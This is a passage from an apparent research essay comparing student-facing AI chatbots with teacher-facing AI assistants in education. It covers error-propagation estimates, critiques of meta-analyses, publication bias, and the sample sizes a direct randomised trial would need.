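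Schools can also make a check more effective without taking more of the teacher's time. The Michigan software left the comment box empty, and the other teaching-assistant trial showed drafts only after grading, so that accepting the model's text was not the easiest option. Eedi's approval button makes accepting easier than disagreeing, since approval takes one click and disagreeing takes typing. Nobody has yet compared these designs by counting how many planted errors get past the teacher or tutor with each.

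## Comparing the two deployments on errors and on learning

A short formula gives a rough count of the wrong answers that get past everyone under each deployment. If a student receives n answers written by a model, each answer has a chance e of being wrong, and whoever checks them catches a share d of the errors, then

undetected errors per student = n × e × (1 − d)

Suppose a student gets 40 answers over a term and 2 of them (5%) are wrong. If the answers come from a chatbot, only the student checks them. In the experiment with a deliberately faulty statistics chatbot, learners reported about 15% of its errors. At that rate, an average of 1.7 errors remain. If the same answers arrive on worksheets and the teacher has caught 70% of the errors, an average of 0.6 remain. If the teacher prints the worksheets unread, both errors remain, which is worse than with the chatbot.

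| Who checks the 40 answers | Share of errors caught | Errors left per student | Chance that a student has none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student using a chatbot | 15% | 1.7 | 18% |
| Teacher who checks carefully | 70% | 0.6 | 55% |
| Nobody | 0% | 2.0 | 13% |

Every input here is illustrative except the 15%, which is a reporting rate, so students may notice more errors than they report. If they caught 40% of all errors, 1.2 would remain, and a teacher would have to catch more than 40% to do better.

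Researchers know little about how many errors real teachers catch. In the British trial where tutors approved each of the model's drafts, the tutors found five errors, which is consistent with a catch rate from about 14% to 71%. At 14%, a teacher would miss 1.7 errors, the same number as students using a chatbot. The figure for unread worksheets also assumes that students believe everything their teacher hands out. If they questioned a worksheet as much as a chatbot, they would miss 1.7 errors there too, though most students probably trust the worksheet more.

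A more accurate model lowers all these totals by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which deployment leaves students with fewer errors unless people also change how carefully they check. The number of answers does matter, since a student who asks a chatbot 200 questions in a term is left with 8.5 errors, far more than a student who gets only 40 answers on worksheets.

An error on a worksheet reaches the whole class. With the chatbot, a class of 25 is left with about 43 errors in total, many of them different. With carefully checked worksheets, the average total is 15, but a little over half of classes have no errors, and in the rest every student has at least one.

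Shared errors are easier to find. If each of the 25 students had an independent 15% chance of catching a given error, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did, and the teacher could then correct it for everyone. The real chance of a correction is lower, because an error that fools one beginner will often fool the others, and a student who notices may keep quiet. A teacher who marks from a faulty answer key will also mark down the students who got the question right.

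The formula leaves out the harm from copying answers. With a perfectly accurate model, it gives zero for both deployments, but estimates from the Turkish chatbot trial suggest that roughly two-thirds of the harm to learning would have remained. Only trials that measure learning can cover both errors and copying.

### What researchers have measured for each deployment

Researchers have run many more trials of tools for students than of tools for teachers. The review that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on November 10, 2026 includes 52 causal papers. Of these, 42 cover student-facing tools and 12 cover educator-facing ones, with two papers counted in both groups.

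To find the 32 papers added since March, Walker and colleagues started with 868 new ones, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. They had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rate 185 of these from 1 to 3 on eight points, such as whether the groups were similar at the start and whether anything besides the tool differed between them. They excluded any paper that scored 1 on any point, which left 81. Researchers then read those 81 and another 16 that the model had not rated, and kept 32.

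The researchers could remove a bad paper that Gemini had accepted, but they would probably never see a good one among the 104 it rejected. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also drew mainly on preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and may have missed papers that appeared only in journals.

Some of the 12 educator papers have little to do with language models. Three came out before ChatGPT. In one, from 2018, teachers wore smart glasses that showed them which students were struggling. Another, from 2021, tested weekly progress reports for home tutors in South Korea.

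Judging by the review's summaries, four of the 12 studies measured what educators did rather than how students scored. They include the English trial of lesson planning and a trial in which AI drafts made teaching assistants about 11 percentage points more likely to give feedback. In a trial with 874 American teachers, AI summaries of assignment reports led students to start and finish more assignments, but their assignment scores did not improve. Only the Turkish trial of an AI teaching assistant gave teachers a language model that they used mainly to write materials and then tested their students.

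The student papers measure learning more often, but mostly over short periods. Some gains lasted three days to a week, and the review found no evidence on whether they persist much longer. In one English trial, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot, or both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, though students preferred it. Two studies of Coursemojo, an AI reading tool, are unusual because they used American state tests. Students who used the tool did better on these tests than other students, but both studies were quasi-experiments, so the schools that used it may have differed in other ways.

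Most of the student studies are also small. Of the 28 papers added since March, 19 had fewer than 250 participants. With 125 students in each of two groups, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or more, much larger than the effect of a typical education programme. Finding "no significant difference" in such a trial doesn't rule out a useful gain or a serious loss.

Trials of the two deployments are risky to compare even when they look alike. In Turkey, a plain chatbot lowered students' exam scores by about 0.2 SD, while giving teachers an assistant left average scores unchanged. But the students with the chatbot took an exam on exercises they had just practised, while the students whose teachers had the assistant took external exams at the end of a term. An exam on the day's exercises is probably much more sensitive to lost practice, so the tests may explain part of the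 gap, and the gap alone doesn't show that giving the model to teachers is safer.

### Why pooled averages mislead

Researchers could in principle compare the two deployments by pooling the trials of each in a *meta-analysis*, which averages the results of many studies and usually gives larger studies more weight. But Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes serious problems with the meta-analyses of AI in education so far, all 39 of which report substantial benefits.

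In *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled 133 studies and found that language models raised knowledge and skills by an average of 0.75 SD. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 77th. The effect is more than seven times the median in the review of 747 education trials, which is a reason to be suspicious.

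They covered only tools for students, so their average cannot show whether giving a model to teachers would work better or worse. They also did not require included studies to give the final test without the model, so if students had the chatbot open during the test, its help would count as learning. The knowledge and skills category also mixes test scores with measures such as critical thinking and, in some cases, time spent on a task.

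Results also varied widely between studies. Huang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their margin of error, from 0.64 to 0.87 SD, applies to the average effect, not to the effect any one school should expect. Tools that acted as tutors had an average effect of 0.90 SD, compared with 0.44 SD for tools that only supplied information or help with a task. About 81% of the studies were in higher education, 78% were in Asia, and only five were about mathematics.

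Gains did not rise steadily with length of use, although Huang and colleagues describe longer use as bringing larger gains. Studies lasting less than a week averaged 0.62 SD, while those lasting one to four weeks averaged 0.39. Studies over eight weeks had the largest gains, at 1.02 SD, but they may have differed from the others in many ways besides length.

When results vary this much, the average depends heavily on which tools researchers study. Suppose ten trials find that a plain chatbot lowers scores by 0.2 SD, and ten find that a tutor used in lessons raises them by 0.3 SD. The average is a gain of 0.05 SD, which is wrong for both tools. Ten more trials of the tutor with the same result would raise the average to 0.13 SD, even though neither tool had changed. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told Barshay that pooling all uses of AI is like asking whether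 mathematics education works, when the answer depends on how people teach it.

### What the audit found

Patrick O'Neill, a professor at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found serious flaws in them. Barshay reports that many of the underlying studies could not show how much AI itself had helped. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. Another found that students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, which is not evidence of learning. Some studies cited papers on generative AI supposedly published before the technology was public.

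The 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) also covers the finding that they are fatally flawed. In NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, the researcher Ben Williamson quotes O'Neill's conclusion that none of the papers gave a valid basis for its claims.

The audit probably doesn't cover the preprint by Huang and colleagues, because all 14 papers it examined appeared in journals. Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who hosted a webinar on the problem, told Barshay that all of these meta-analyses are flawed, but an audit of 14 papers can't prove that. Huang and colleagues also say they excluded studies whose comparison group learned by a different method, which would avoid one of the faults O'Neill found.

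Huang and colleagues, though, took their rule for keeping results independent of one another from a meta-analysis in which Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and found that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.87 SD. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes numerous errors in that meta-analysis, including in how it took data from the studies. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the publisher retracted it in April 2026, several months after Huang and colleagues posted their preprint. The rule itself may still be sound.

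### How far the averages disagree

*Publication bias* may also make the averages too high. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and O'Neill found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. A study with 30 students in each group needs a gap of about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD and journals took only significant gains, every published study of that size would report a gain of at least about 0.5 SD.

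About 80% of the studies that Huang and colleagues pooled had 100 participants or fewer. But the larger studies still averaged an effect of 0.64 SD, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, tries to correct for publication bias across 67 meta-analyses. The correction cuts the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD. They estimate that a new study could find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD, so a school can predict almost nothing from the average.

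Averages for narrower questions, which should be more useful, also disagree. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a gain of 0.14 SD in programming courses, which could easily be due to chance, and the result depended strongly on whether students could use AI during the test. *LLAMA LIMA* found a larger gain of 0.52 SD in mathematics, but the reported spread implies that true effects range from a loss of about 0.3 SD to a gain of about 1.3 SD across studies. The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) gives the preliminary result of O'Neill's ongoing analysis, which pools well-designed experiments.

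| Source | What the researchers pooled | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 123 comparisons of knowledge and skills, from tools for students | 0.75 |
| *LLAMA LIMA* | Studies of AI in mathematics teaching | 0.52 |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results, corrected for publication bias | 0.20 |
| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* | 10 studies of programming | 0.14 |
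| O'Neill, in The Hechinger Report | 44 well-designed experiments | About 0 |

An average effect of zero can combine large benefits and large harms. In O'Neill's 44 experiments, the effects of AI ranged from very helpful to very harmful. A reviewer could get almost any average in the table by choosing which results to pool, and none of these averages measures the difference between the two deployments.

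*Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* adds that the tests are a problem. Researchers may, for example, write their own tests or match them too closely to what the AI tool taught. Meta-analyses outside AI also have weak methods. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 247 meta-analyses of school programmes and found that few used the statistical methods that experts agree on.

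### A direct trial of both deployments

None of the 52 papers in the Stanford review compares a tool for students with a tool for teachers. The closest are the two counted in both the student and teacher groups. In one, Ferman and colleagues (2021) gave about 19,000 Brazilian students essay feedback from AI alone, from AI and human graders, or from neither. The AI feedback raised essay scores, and adding human graders did not raise them further, although students thought the combined feedback was better. The other is the British trial of supervised tutoring, which had no group using the model without a supervisor. Neither study tested lesson planning.

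A direct trial could randomly assign each class to get a tutor for students, a planning assistant for the teacher, both tools or neither. Both tools would run on the same model, and all students would take the same tests without AI help at the end of term and again some months later.

The group with both tools is important because each tool may change the other's effect. Suppose the average score is 50 with neither tool, 48 with only the student tool and 49 with only the teacher tool. If the effects simply added up, classes with both would score 47. They might score 44 instead if the teacher has a model write the homework and the students have a model answer it, so that nobody works through the questions. They might score higher than 47 if teachers use the time they save to help students who are struggling with the tutor.

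The trial could also provide measured values to replace the made-up numbers in the error formula. Subject experts could check random samples of the tutor's replies and the assistant's draft worksheets to estimate the error rate for each. Comparing the drafts with the worksheets that teachers handed out would show how many errors teachers caught. A few test questions on the points where experts found errors would show which errors students had come to believe.

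### How many students the trial would need

The trial should be able to detect an effect as small as 0.11 SD, which is how much motivation fell among students whose teachers had the Turkish assistant. Suppose for now that researchers could assign each student separately. With n students in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two group averages by √(2/n) SD, called the standard error.

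Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. But if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the trial would miss it about half the time. The true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

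So 0.11 has to equal 2.8 × √(2/n). Rearranging gives n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.11)², or about 1,300 students per group.

That is too few for a trial that assigns whole classes. Students in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar level of ability, so their scores tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15, testing a second student from the same class gives researchers less information than testing a student from a different class.

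The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the intraclass correlation. For classes of 25, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so each class gives about as much information as 5.4 unrelated students. Each group would need 1,300 × 4.6, or about 6,000 students in 240 classes, and the whole trial would need about 24,000.

The 0.15 is an assumption, and researchers planning a real trial would estimate it from local records. They could also reduce the sample by adjusting for students' earlier exam scores. If those scores explained half of the variation both within and between classes, about 3,000 students per group would be enough. The scores might not predict motivation well, so the researchers should also survey motivation before the trial, which the Turkish researchers did not do.

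The Turkish trial detected a fall of 0.11 SD with only 2,816 students. Each rated about five courses, which gives more information per student, and motivation may have varied less between classes than the assumed 0.15. But small trials that reach significance also tend to overstate the effect. If the true fall were 0.08 SD, a new trial would need almost twice as many students.

Detecting whether the tools affect each other takes twice as many students per group as detecting an effect of the same size between two groups, because the estimate combines four averages instead of two. If researchers assumed that the tools don't affect each other, they could compare the two groups that have the student tool with the two that don't, and do the same for the teacher tool. They would then need half as many students per group as for a comparison of two groups.

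If half the students ignored the tutor, its average effect would halve, and the trial would need four times as many students to detect it. Students and teachers in the group with neither tool could also use ordinary chatbots, which would shrink the differences between groups further. Researchers would have to record what everyone used.

A trial this large would be unusual but has precedent. One trial in the Stanford review tested AI-written study messages and covered 28,833 undergraduates in an online economics course in Turkey, though it was easier to organise because it needed no classroom teachers. A trial of the tutor could use fewer students if researchers assigned it at random within each class, since classmates would have the same teacher and lessons. However, students with the tutor might share its answers with those without it. This design wouldn't work for the planning assistant,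 because a teacher usually plans one lesson for the whole class.
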